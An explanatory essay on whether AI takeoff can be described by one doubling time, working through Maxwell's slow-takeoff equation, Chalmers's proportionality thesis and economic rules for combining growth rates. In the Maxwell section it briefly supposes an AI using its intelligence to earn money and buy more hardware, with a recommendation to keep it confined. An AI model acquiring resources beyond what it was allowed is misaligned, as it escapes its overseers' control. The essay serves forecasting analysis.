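# Can AI Takeoff Be Modelled with a Single Doubling Time?

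## What is a doubling time, and what would it mean for AI takeoff to have one?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work. A machine better than people at all intellectual work could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Researchers' estimates of how long takeoff would last range from minutes to centuries. Many of them argue in terms of a doubling time, which is the time a growing quantity takes to become twice as large.

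Behind every doubling time lies a growth rate, the proportional increase of a quantity per unit of time. A town of 10,000 people that gains 300 in a year has grown by 3%, and so has a city of a million that gains 30,000. If growth is steady and continuous at a rate g, then

doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Yearly percentages already contain a year of compounding, so they need a small conversion first: an increase of p over a year corresponds to a continuous rate of ln(1 + p). Growth of 3% a year gives g = 0.0296 and a doubling time of about 23 years. Growth of 100% a year gives g = 0.693 and a doubling time of exactly one year, as it must. For small percentages, dividing 70 by the percentage comes close enough.

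Small differences in doubling time lead to large differences in total growth. Over ten years, a quantity that doubles every two years grows 32-fold, and one that doubles every year grows 1,024-fold.

### Four shapes of growth

A second doubling need not take as long as the first. The four processes below all take two years to double the first time, but their later doubling times differ.

| Shape of growth | Successive doubling times, in years | Time for ten doublings |
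|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2, 4, 8, 16, … | about 2,000 years |
| Exponential | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 20 years |
| Super-exponential, not singular | 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, … | about 6 years |
| Singular | 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | just under 4 years |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. Only exponential growth has a single doubling time, because its yearly gain rises in proportion to the quantity itself.

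In the last two rows the doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, so growth is super-exponential. The bottom row comes from a thought experiment published in 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI. In it, computing speed doubles in two years through the work of AI researchers that run on those same computers. Once the computers are twice as fast, so are the researchers, and the next doubling takes one year, then half a year, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Growth is called singular if it would reach infinity at a finite date, assuming the model held for ever. Solomonoff's series is an example of hyperbolic growth, the best-known kind of singular growth, in which every doubling takes half of the time left before that date.

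The third row starts with the same two entries as the fourth, but its terms shrink so slowly that their sum has no upper limit. A thousand doublings take about fifteen years, yet the quantity never becomes infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, criticises a common way of modelling AI progress for conflating faster-than-exponential growth with growth that becomes infinite in finite time. Modellers often set the rate of improvement proportional to some power of the current level. A power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth and any higher power gives hyperbolic growth, so in that family of equations all faster-than-exponential growth becomes infinite in finite time. If the rate is instead proportional to the level multiplied by its own logarithm, the quantity grows as an exponential of an exponential and always stays finite.

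Ord also gives a simpler example, in which a measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. In the smooth curve that Ord fits to these figures, successive doublings take roughly 3.7, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0 months. The doubling times shrink too slowly to produce a singularity, though someone might infer one from the rising growth rates.

Few people who use singular models expect a real quantity to reach infinity. Ord treats these models as describing growth only until some limit that the model leaves out takes over. Exponential growth also lasts only for a time, and in practice it tends to bend into an S-curve as doubling times lengthen. Any claim about a constant doubling time therefore applies to a limited period, and the length of that period matters as much as the doubling time itself.

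### Capability, efficiency and output

A doubling time has to be the doubling time of something. Arguments about takeoff move between at least three candidates, often without notice.

AI capability, meaning what AI systems can do, is the quantity people care about most and the hardest to measure. It has no agreed unit, and the same progress can look linear on one reasonable scale and exponential on another. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which is built around an economic model of takeoff, gets round this by counting tasks. It estimates the share of all cognitive tasks in the economy that AI could readily automate, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would pay for itself, that organisations could adopt it within a year if they made it a priority, and that there is enough computing power to replace all the workers concerned. The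 report's main measure of takeoff is the time this share takes to rise from 20% to 100%. That is a sensible way to time a takeoff, but it cannot give a lasting doubling time, because a share can double only about 2.3 times between 20% and 100%.

Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that one unit of computing power yields. It is easier to handle because it has a natural unit and no nearby ceiling. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, even if no copy is more intelligent. Ord therefore calls runaway growth in efficiency an "efficiency explosion", as distinct from an intelligence explosion. A model of efficiency alone may understate what happens, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But even unlimited efficiency might leave AI short of human ability in some fields. Much recent progress has come from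 training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord sees no guarantee that extra computing power would help as much where answers can't be checked this way.

World output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, has the longest record and the clearest definition. Davidson puts its recent growth at about 3% a year, which gives the 23-year doubling time worked out above. But output is only loosely linked to AI. In the growth model behind the *Takeoff speeds report*, if physical capital and technology stay fixed, even unlimited growth in cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold, or two doublings. This is because thinking can't replace physical inputs, such as the materials and machines needed to build a house.

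Davidson separates a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact. Either could be faster. Regulation and safety concerns might keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades. Or adoption delays might shorten as systems improve, so that the economic effects arrive more suddenly than the capabilities did.

Experts' forecasts show how wide the gap could be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116. Some of that 69-year gap may come from the survey's wording, since framing a question differently shifted answers by ten to fifteen years even when the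 definition stayed the same. The review also found that, even with clear definitions, people with similar training who look at the same data reach very different conclusions.

### How authors define the speed of takeoff

The oldest definition in common use is a duration. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from a human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises his answer as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. This definition specifies how long takeoff lasts but not how growth is spread over that time. A one-year takeoff could consist of ten doublings of about five weeks each, or of one slow doubling followed by several fast ones.

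Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, objects that both ends of Bostrom's interval are hard to pin down. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra prefers to ask how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would fit into one calendar year once AI does all the intellectual work of science. On the fast view, AI that is already far beyond human ability creates technologies in months, weeks or days that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the world still becomes unrecognisable within years, whereas Bostrom used "slow" to mean decades or centuries.

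In a 2018 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* generalizes this to other intervals, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, many times the present rate, so even this slow takeoff would be hard to miss. Critics dispute whether output is the right measure.

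Davidson restates the test as the ratio of each doubling time to the next. If output doubled in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow, and reports that Christiano's best guess in 2017 was about 2. Davidson guessed that there would be a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 and then a run of ratios slightly below 2, and put the chance that some ratio exceeds 8 at more than 20%.

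Comparing these numbers with the table of growth shapes shows that even the standard picture of a *slow* takeoff has no single doubling time. If the doubling time were constant, the ratio of each doubling time to the next would always be 1. In Solomonoff's series the ratio is always 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 24 years, the whole infinite series takes 48.

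The economist Robin Hanson comes much closer to a single number in *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). Hanson reads economic history as a series of eras, each with a fairly steady doubling time and each growing 60 to 250 times as fast as the last. The present economy doubles in about 15 years. One more such jump, which Hanson thinks machines with human-level minds could set off, would leave an economy that doubles in "a week to a month". (Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives about three months and three weeks, so "weeks to months" is the safer reading.) If the change came on as gradually as the Industrial Revolution did, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from trend. It might then grow a million-fold in the next two years, which is twenty doublings, or about one every five weeks. On this account, takeoff is a switch from one exponential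 to another, and a forecaster who knew the new doubling time would know most of what there is to know about growth after the switch.

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map the disagreements about AI risk, sorts the well-known positions by their predictions of economic growth after human-level AI. Hanson expects a doubling time of weeks to months, while a sceptic expects one of years or longer. Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, both expect roughly hyperbolic growth, which has no fixed doubling time. They disagree about whether the world economy will go through complete doublings of about a year as growth accelerates.

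### What a single doubling time requires

For takeoff to have a single doubling time, the pace of improvement must stay proportional to the level already reached, so that doubling the level always doubles the pace. In Bostrom's formula, the rate of change in intelligence equals optimisation power (the effort going into improvement) divided by recalcitrance (the difficulty of making the system smarter). If effort grows in proportion to intelligence, growth is exponential when difficulty stays constant, faster than exponential when difficulty falls, and slower when it rises. Economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case for this reason, though a process can stay close to exponential for a long time without being exactly so.

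Early data do little to show which side a process is on. A forecaster who has seen only the first doubling could be looking at any of the table's four rows. Extending the two-year doubling time gives a 32-fold increase by the tenth year. If the process is linear, the increase is only sixfold. If it follows the third row, there are more than eighty doublings by then, and if it follows the fourth, the model breaks down in year four. Ord points out more generally that, without strong assumptions about the form of the growth law, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out.

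The claim being tested is that one number can summarise AI takeoff well enough to forecast it over a stretch long enough to matter. For this to hold, the doublings must be nearly equal in length, though they can vary a little. Growth in the measured quantity must also predict growth in whatever is being forecast, whether that is the ability of the systems, the amount of work they do or the size of the economy around them.

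## How does the simplest doubling-time argument for a slow takeoff work?

The simplest argument for a slow takeoff assumes that growth will be exponential and asks how long the doubling time would be. John Maxwell's *Why AI may not foom*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the early 2010s, gets an answer from one equation and one estimate. An AI as good at AI research as all the world's AI researchers put together would, on Maxwell's figures, take about 58 years to double the quality of its software. ("Foom" is the forum's word for a very sudden takeoff.)

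Maxwell was responding to a debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies down if each fission sets off slightly less than one more on average and runs away if it sets off slightly more. Maxwell objected that the comparison gives no time scale for AI, because the two-minute doubling time of neutron activity in Enrico Fermi's experiment doesn't show how fast software can improve. Yudkowsky also expected that a system using its improvements to improve itself further would either fizzle out or explode. But Yudkowsky's equation was an ordinary exponential, and Maxwell pointed out that rabbit populations and bank balances also grow exponentially, slowly enough for people to keep up.

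### The proportionality thesis

Maxwell starts from *The Singularity* (2010), in which the philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's argument for an intelligence explosion premise by premise. Chalmers found that the crucial premise is a "proportionality thesis": when systems become more intelligent, their capacity to design intelligent systems rises at least in proportion. If people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. Seven or eight such steps double intelligence, and 49 multiply it by more than a hundred.

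The thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. A 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains multiply out to about 21%, so intelligence would never double. But Chalmers argued that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who differed only modestly from an average person but could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing of importance.

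That example is suggestive, but the thesis is easy to doubt in other fields. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers repeats a parody he heard from a teacher in a Berkeley audience, in which a "superteacher" trains even better teachers, who train better ones still, leading to a "teaching explosion". Few people expect one, partly because a teacher who is 10% better does not obviously produce pupils who teach 10% better. Chalmers thought that the case for an intelligence explosion might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and regretted that none of the 26 commentaries on the original paper had focused on it.

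The thesis also covers only how good a successor each system can build, not how long the work takes. If each generation brings a 10% gain, intelligence doubles about every seven years when a generation takes a year, and about every seven months when it takes a month. Chalmers also combines the thesis with Solomonoff's series, making each machine twice as fast as its designer as well as 10% more intelligent, and intelligence then grows without limit in a finite time. The proportionality thesis holds in all three cases, so an argument for a slow takeoff needs a further premise about speed.

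### One equation and one estimate

Maxwell turns the thesis into a rate:

du/dt = s × u, with s = h × e

Here u is the quality of the AI's software, h is the amount of hardware it runs on, and e is the ease of finding further improvements. The AI's intelligence is u × h, so the equation makes research output proportional to intelligence. The constant s is like the interest rate on a savings account, and the doubling time is ln 2 / s. Doubling the hardware halves the doubling time, because Maxwell assumes the search for improvements can be split perfectly among more processors.

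Only the product of h and e matters, and Maxwell gets it by comparing AI with people. An AI exactly as capable as the world's AI researchers working together should make progress as fast as they do. People have not produced explosive progress in AI, so an AI that equals them will not produce it either, at least at first.

Maxwell supposes that AI reaches this parity in 2080, the median date LessWrong users gave in 2011 for a "singularity", and pretends that AI research began in 2000. The software then embodies 80 years of research, so u = 80. The AI adds one research-year per calendar year, so du/dt = 1. That gives s = 1/80, or 1.25% a year, and a doubling time of ln 2 × 80, or about 55 years. Maxwell's figure of 58 years probably comes from rounding the rate down to 1.2%.

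Growth at this rate is very slow. Ten years after parity, the AI would be doing 1.13 research-years of work per year. Its software would take 184 years to become ten times as good. Even if the human researchers kept working alongside it at their old pace, the first doubling would take 32 years instead of 55.

Maxwell recognised that the rate stays constant only if the hardware does. An AI with four times the hardware would double its software quality in 14 years. If it could use its extra intelligence to earn money and buy more hardware, s would keep rising and the doubling time would keep falling. Maxwell therefore recommended keeping such an AI confined, and thought that careful planning could stop an AI that was not yet superintelligent from acquiring more hardware.

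### When do doublings stay equally long?

Even with fixed hardware, e could change as researchers use up the easy improvements. Maxwell describes each possible improvement by how much it multiplies performance and how much intellectual work it takes. A sensible researcher starts with the improvements that give the most performance for the least work. We can then divide the improvements, in that order, into tiers that each double software quality. If every improvement adds 10%, a tier contains seven or eight of them. A single breakthrough that more than doubles performance spans several tiers.

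An AI that has completed one tier can do twice as much work per year. The doubling time therefore stays the same if the next tier is twice as hard, falls if it is less than twice as hard, and rises if it is more than twice as hard. The table applies this rule to Maxwell's example, with a first doubling of 55 years.

| Difficulty of each tier relative to the one before | Successive doubling times, in years | Time for ten doublings |
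|---|---|---|
| The same | 55, 28, 14, 7, … | about 110 years |
| 1.5 times | 55, 42, 31, 23, … | about 210 years |
| 2 times | 55, 55, 55, 55, … | about 550 years |
| 3 times | 55, 83, 125, 187, … | about 6,300 years |

The argument gives no reason to favor the third row over the others. Maxwell compares the difficulty of the tiers to whether an efficient algorithm exists for some task. In both cases the answer is already fixed, but nobody knows it until someone does the work. Maxwell therefore claims only a "decent chance" that growth would be exponential or slower.

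Another model in the same post behaves very differently. Maxwell tried splitting the AI's ability into two quantities, cognitive ability c and "metaknowledge" m, meaning knowledge about how to think and how to acquire knowledge. Each grows at a rate proportional to both:

dc/dt = p × c × m and dm/dt = q × c × m

where p and q are constants. In Maxwell's trial runs, a wide range of settings produced an extremely sharp takeoff. The reason is simple if p and q are equal and the two quantities start out equal. They then stay equal, so c grows in proportion to its own square, and that is hyperbolic growth. Starting from the same 1.25% a year, c would double in 40 years, again in 20 and again in 10, and would reach infinity after 80. Maxwell, who admitted to knowing little about systems of equations like this one, preferred the single equation mainly because it was the obvious place to start. That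 is a fair reason for beginning with it, but no evidence that AI will follow it.

A commenter on the post objected that the growth rate need not stay constant. The commenter said that people cannot redesign their own minds but an AI can, so its growth might be 1.25% in the first year, 2.5% in the second and 6% in the third, and its ability might double in five years. This puzzled Maxwell, because if improvement is proportional to current ability, the AI is still gaining 1.25% of an ever larger number. The commenter conceded that the example was badly stated, but added that solving early problems may make later ones easier. Maxwell agreed that this was possible, but thought diminishing returns would work against it and that it was not obvious which effect would be stronger.

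The commenter's percentages rise far too steeply for the mechanism first proposed. If the growth rate rose in proportion to ability, 1.25% in the first year would become about 1.27% in the second, and the first doubling would take about 40 years. But the underlying worry that each tier may be less than twice as hard as the last is sound.

### Why the answer comes out in decades

All four rows of the tier table begin with 55 years, including the explosive ones. That first doubling makes the takeoff look slow, and it comes entirely from the number 80. Under Maxwell's parity assumption,

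first doubling time ≈ 0.69 × years of research before parity

when growth is exponential. No fact about algorithms, chips or minds enters this formula except through the date of parity.

The starting date is arbitrary, as another commenter complained. Counting from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth launched AI as a field, gives u = 124 and a doubling time of about 86 years. The commenter noted that the ancient Greeks discovered some of the mathematics and logic that AI needs. Counting from Aristotle's logic gives about 1,700 years, even though the AI in 2080 is the same in every case.

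Oddly, the formula also links early parity to a fast takeoff, whatever the cause. If parity came in 2030 instead of 2080, the doubling time would be 21 years. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a blog post that Maxwell called the best available source on the pace of AI so far, Hanson guessed that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the full distance would take 200 to 400 years, and the formula would give a doubling time of roughly 140 to 280 years. Progress since then has been far faster than the guess implied. Maxwell also suggested applying the method to single projects such as EURISKO, a self-modifying program by computer scientist Douglas Lenat. If such a program matched its author after five years of work, the formula would give it a doubling time of three and a half years.

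Weighting research-years by the size of the research community solves part of the problem. Maxwell counts 2001 and 2079 equally, although a larger field does more research in a year. If research effort instead grows by 5% a year, all the work from 2000 to 2080 adds up to only about 20 years at the 2080 level of effort, and the doubling time falls to about 14 years. Starting the count in 1956 or with Aristotle barely changes this, because the early years contribute so little. Using research effort as a measure of quality remains a larger problem.

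If human researchers in 2080 are doubling software efficiency every year, an AI equal to all of them will also double it in one year. This scenario is the same as before, except that progress is now measured in efficiency instead of research-years. In the last year before parity, the software went from 79 to 80 on the research-year scale, a gain of about 1.3%, while its efficiency rose by 100%.

Maxwell's equation produces a slow takeoff because it measures software quality, u, in research-years. The same number therefore represents both how much research has gone into the software and how much research the software can do, so one more year of research after eighty makes the AI only 1.25% more productive. If that year's work doubles the software's efficiency, it also doubles the number of copies at work. Research output may less than double, but it is likely to rise by much more than 1.25%.

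Evidence in the post itself also points to a faster rate. To show how slowly software improves, Maxwell cited a study of compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a processor. Compiler research from about 1970 to 2001 made typical programs run 3.3 times faster if they worked with whole numbers and 8.1 times faster if they worked with decimals, which implies doubling times of about 18 and 10 years. An AI that only matched the compiler researchers would therefore double performance three to five times as fast as Maxwell's 55-year doubling time implies. A commenter added that recompiling an old program understates progress, because new programs for the same scientific problem, such as simulating electrically conducting fluids, were often about a thousand times faster, or ten doublings.

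Efficiency is not the only reasonable scale either. Chalmers conceded that if the argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps its logarithm. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad reports that leading chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but that exponential improvements in hardware have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Thorstad takes this as evidence that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. But Ord explains that the standard Elo rating in chess is the logarithm of a player's strength, so a steady rise in Elo means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The relevant scale for Maxwell's argument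 is the one on which a gain in the software produces an equal gain in research output, and we can't identify that scale by counting years.

Maxwell made modest claims for the model. One commenter disliked seeing schematic equations treated as if they meant something, and Maxwell replied that they deserve no more weight than words. Another objected that the world's AI researchers are nothing like a single mind. Maxwell agreed that a single number for research ability is a coarse approximation, but thought coarse approximations were all anyone had.

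The parity assumption can also mislead about how fast AI research will go once AI takes it over. AI might pass parity quickly, or skip it altogether if there are enough chips to run very many AI researchers at once. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. An eightfold speed-up would cut Maxwell's 55 years to about seven. If human researchers were already doubling efficiency every year, the same speed-up would cut the doubling time to six weeks.

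## When is an overall rate of progress a sum of individual rates?

Maxwell's argument uses a single rate of progress for all the world's AI researchers, though thousands of people work on different problems at different speeds. The overall rate is in some cases the sum of their individual rates and in others an average, which can change from year to year even if every individual rate stays the same.

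### One researcher among 10,000

Suppose 10,000 equally productive people work on AI, and each does one researcher-year of work per year. Their total output is 10,000 researcher-years per year, and their average output is one. An AI that matches one researcher raises the total by 0.01%, to 10,001. An AI that matches all of them combined raises it to 20,000. If the community has been doubling software efficiency every year, and progress is proportional to the work done, the first AI shortens the doubling time by 53 minutes and the second by six months.

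People could fairly call either AI "as good as human AI researchers", so it matters which one they mean. Maxwell meant the second. The average is a poor measure of the difference, because the first AI leaves it at one and the second raises it to almost two, even though no person has become more productive.

Individual rates add up when they measure contributions to the same shared product. If each researcher's work makes a shared piece of software about 0.007% more efficient per year, 10,000 researchers together improve it at a continuous rate of about 70% a year, which is one doubling. Growth rates in the researchers' own productivity don't add up in this way. If all 10,000 become 10% more productive each year, the community also becomes 10% more productive, not 100,000%.

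Researchers differ in productivity. If the best 1% of 10,000 researchers do half of the work, each of those 100 people does 50 researcher-years per year and each of the others does about half of one. An AI that matches one of the best then adds 0.5% to the total, about a hundred times as much as an AI that matches one of the rest. A commenter on *Why AI may not foom* thought the gap could be wider, because a very intelligent person may have an insight in seconds that a thousand dim people would not reach in hours. Adding up researcher-years is a poor way to measure progress on problems like that.

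### Factors that multiply

Growth rates themselves add when the quantity of interest is a product. Effective compute is one example, since it equals computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Take two factors that both start at 1, and let one grow 10% a year and the other 100%. After a year the product is 1.1 × 2 = 2.2, a rise of 120%, and it rises by another 120% every year after that. The yearly percentages add up to only 110, but the continuous rates add exactly: 0.095 + 0.693 = 0.788. Dividing each rate by ln 2 turns this into a rule for doubling times:

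1/D = 1/D1 + 1/D2

The slow factor doubles every 7.3 years and the fast one every year, so their product doubles every 0.88 years, or about ten and a half months. A slow factor adds a little to the product's growth rate and never reduces it.

*On Phenomenology of Complex Scientific Systems* (2011) uses this rule to explain why particle colliders, fusion experiments and computers improved exponentially for decades. Their performance is a product of several factors, so a gain in any factor improves the performance of the whole machine, and engineers tend to set each new target as a percentage gain on the last. Maxwell guessed that intelligence might also be a product of processing speed, neuron density, mental algorithms and a few other factors.

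A product of several factors can also keep growing at a steady rate when one factor stalls, provided another speeds up. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004. Chipmakers began putting several processor cores on each chip instead, and computations per dollar stayed on trend. DRAM, the main working memory in computers, fell behind its earlier trend. Its makers quadrupled the capacity of a chip every three years for two decades, but from 1998 they only doubled it every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 they doubled it only once.

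### Parts that add

Now let the same two quantities be parts of a total, such as the output of two teams that do the same kind of work. In the first year the total goes from 2 to 3.1, a rise of 55%, which is the average of the two rates. The fast part then makes up 65% of the total, so the second year's average leans towards it and the total grows 68%. By the tenth year the total is growing 99.6% a year. In general,

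g = w1 × g1 + w2 × g2

where g1 and g2 are the parts' growth rates and w1 and w2 are their current shares of the total. The rates are constant in this example, but the shares are not.

In the course notes *Introduction to Demographic Heterogeneity*, Josh Goldstein gives a formula from his fellow demographer Nathan Keyfitz for the speed of this drift. If every part grows at a constant rate, the total's growth rate rises at a speed equal to the variance of the parts' rates, meaning their average squared distance from the mean, weighted by size. In the example, the total's continuous rate starts at 0.394 and at first rises by about 0.09 a year. If the two parts had grown at 9% and 11% instead, the overall rate would have risen by only a tenth of a percentage point in ten years, which a forecaster could ignore.

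One of Goldstein's exercises starts in 1970 with 200 million people in the United States, growing 0.75% a year, and 50 million in Mexico, growing 3.5%. Together they grow 1.3% a year at first. Extending that combined rate for fifty years gives 479 million people in 2020, while letting each country grow at its own rate gives 579 million. The two countries' 2020 censuses counted about 457 million, fewer than either forecast, mainly because Mexico's growth slowed sharply. The single-rate forecast came closer, even though the arithmetic behind the two-rate forecast was right. Forecasting the parts of a total separately helps only if their growth rates are steadier than the total's.

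When the fast-growing part starts out small, the drift in the overall growth rate is easy to miss. Suppose the combined output of the 10,000 researchers in the earlier example grows 10% a year, while an AI that starts with the output of one researcher doubles its output every year. Total output grows 10.1% in the fifth year and 12% in the tenth, so the trend looks steady for a decade. It then grows 37% in the fifteenth year and 91% in the twentieth, even though the researchers' and the AI's individual growth rates never change.

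### Parts that wait for each other

Some parts cannot replace each other. Consider a job with two stages that each take half of the time. One stage gets 10% faster every year and the other gets 100% faster. The time for the whole job is the sum of the two stage times, which makes the overall speed a harmonic mean:

speed = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

where a and b are the speeds of the two stages, both starting at 1. The job gets 42% faster in the first year, 31% faster in the second and about 10% faster in the tenth. By then the slow stage takes up 99.7% of the time. If the other stage became instantaneous, the job would speed up by only a quarter of one percent.

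Programmers know this as Amdahl's law. Maxwell's example was a programmer who spends 5% of the working day looking through code. A tool that eliminated that time would make the programmer only about 5% faster. Maxwell thought this was why Douglas Engelbart did not set off runaway growth when he tried to multiply his team's productivity by improving its computer tools. Maxwell thought the same might apply to an AI whose work is spread evenly over many modules, because almost all of them would need radical improvement before the whole became much better.

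Commenters on the post replied that an economy also has many different parts and has still doubled repeatedly. When one input limits everything else, people have a strong incentive to find a substitute, as they did when mineral oil replaced whale oil. Substitution changes which rule applies, because the supplies of two oils that do the same job add together. The total's growth rate then approaches that of the faster-growing oil. But this requires that a substitute exists and arrives in time to matter.

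The economist Bryan Caplan's *Tell Me the Growth Rate* raises the same issue with a puzzle. Half of an economy's sectors grow 4% a year for ever and the rest stagnate. Caplan was strongly tempted to say that the economy grows 2% a year for ever. Commenters answered that the growing half would come to dominate, so the rate would approach 4%. The answer depends on how people change their spending as the growing sectors' goods get cheaper. If they keep spending half of their money on those goods, growth stays at 2%. If they switch to them strongly enough, it approaches 4%. If they spend more and more of their money on the goods that remain scarce, it approaches zero. Caplan also asked whether it would matter if the growing sectors were all in virtual reality and the stagnant ones supplied food and shelter. It matters a great deal if virtual meals can't replace real ones, though one commenter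 thought it wouldn't matter.

If half of spending always goes to each part, the total behaves like the geometric mean of the two parts, which is the square root of their product. The table adds this case to the worked example.

| How the two parts combine | Growth in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Total increase over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 120% | 120% | 120% | 120% | 120% | 2,656-fold |
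| Sum | 55% | 68% | 79% | 92% | 99.6% | 513-fold |
| Constant shares (geometric mean) | 48% | 48% | 48% | 48% | 48% | 52-fold |
| Bottleneck (harmonic mean) | 42% | 31% | 23% | 14% | 10% | 5-fold |

The last three rows start within 13 percentage points of each other, but after ten years the sum has grown a hundred times as much as the harmonic mean.

### Weights that total more than one

Industries buy from one another, which complicates the arithmetic for a whole economy. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a rule for combining industries' rates of productivity growth, where productivity means output per unit of input:

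economy-wide productivity growth = w1 × g1 + w2 × g2 + …

Each weight w is now the industry's sales divided by the economy's total output, or GDP. Economists call this a Domar weight. The weights can total more than one because sales include goods that other industries use up. If a mill sells $60 of flour to a bakery, and the bakery sells $100 of bread to households, GDP is $100 because the price of the bread already includes the flour. The weights are therefore 0.6 for the mill and 1 for the bakery. If both become 1% more productive, output rises by 1.6%, because the bakery needs less flour per loaf and the flour is also cheaper.

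McNerney, Savoie and colleagues (2018), in *How production networks amplify economic growth*, rewrote this rule so that an economy's growth rate equals its industries' average productivity growth multiplied by the average length of its production chains. They tested it on 35 industries in 40 countries from 1995 to 2009. On average, an industry's own improvements lowered its prices by 1.06% a year and cheaper inputs lowered them by another 1.65%, so most of the fall in prices came from suppliers. In 34 of the 35 industries, prices tended to fall faster in countries where the industry had longer production chains. Countries with longer chains in 1995 also grew faster afterwards, with a correlation of 0.53. That leaves most of the variation between countries unexplained, and some of the link may come from manufacturing countries such as China catching up with richer ones. Chain lengths change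 slowly, though, while productivity growth varies a lot from year to year.

Hulten's rule is exact only for very small changes. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, point out that Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so the rule gives them the same weight and treats equal setbacks to them as equally harmful. But a large loss of electricity would do more damage. When a good that is hard to replace becomes scarce, its price rises so much that its weight increases too. Baqaee and Farhi therefore average the weights from before and after the change. Crude oil went from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979, while production fell 13% below its trend. The 1972 weight gives an estimated loss of 0.23% of world output, and the average weight gives 0.61%.

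The correction works the other way for improvements. When an industry becomes far more productive, its weight tends to shrink, because its goods become cheap and people spend the savings elsewhere. Economists call the resulting slowdown Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi calculated that US productivity would have grown 87% between 1948 and 2014, rather than the actual 68%, if every industry had kept its 1948 weight. So at the level of whole industries, the US economy has behaved more like the table's bottleneck row than its sum row, though the bottleneck was far less severe. Baqaee and Farhi note that rival firms within an industry usually behave more like the sum row, since customers can switch between them.

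Small changes don't show which row applies. Suppose one part accounts for 5% of an economy or research process. If it becomes 1% more productive, the whole gains about 0.05% under any of the last three rules. If it becomes 100 times as productive, the whole grows sixfold when the parts add, by 26% when shares are constant, and by 5% when the other parts are bottlenecks. Data on the modest early gains from AI tools would fit all three forecasts.

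A weighted sum over today's parts also leaves out parts that do not exist yet. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) reports that the arrival and departure of suppliers can plausibly account for about half of Belgium's productivity growth from 2002 to 2018. For every 1% of suppliers that a manufacturer gained, its unit costs fell by about 0.3%. Hulten proved his rule for a perfectly competitive economy, where that effect would be zero.

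### What the history of computing adds

People describe information technology with a single doubling time more often than any other field. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested that description on six long series covering data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five of the series began in the nineteenth century. The team kept only record-breaking data points and accounted for the tendency of neighbouring points to err in the same direction. They could reject a constant doubling time in all six series, and found that the doubling time had been shrinking in each.

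They could not determine the shape of the growth. A hyperbola fitted well, but so did one exponential followed by a steeper one. The projected dates of a singularity were too uncertain to be useful.

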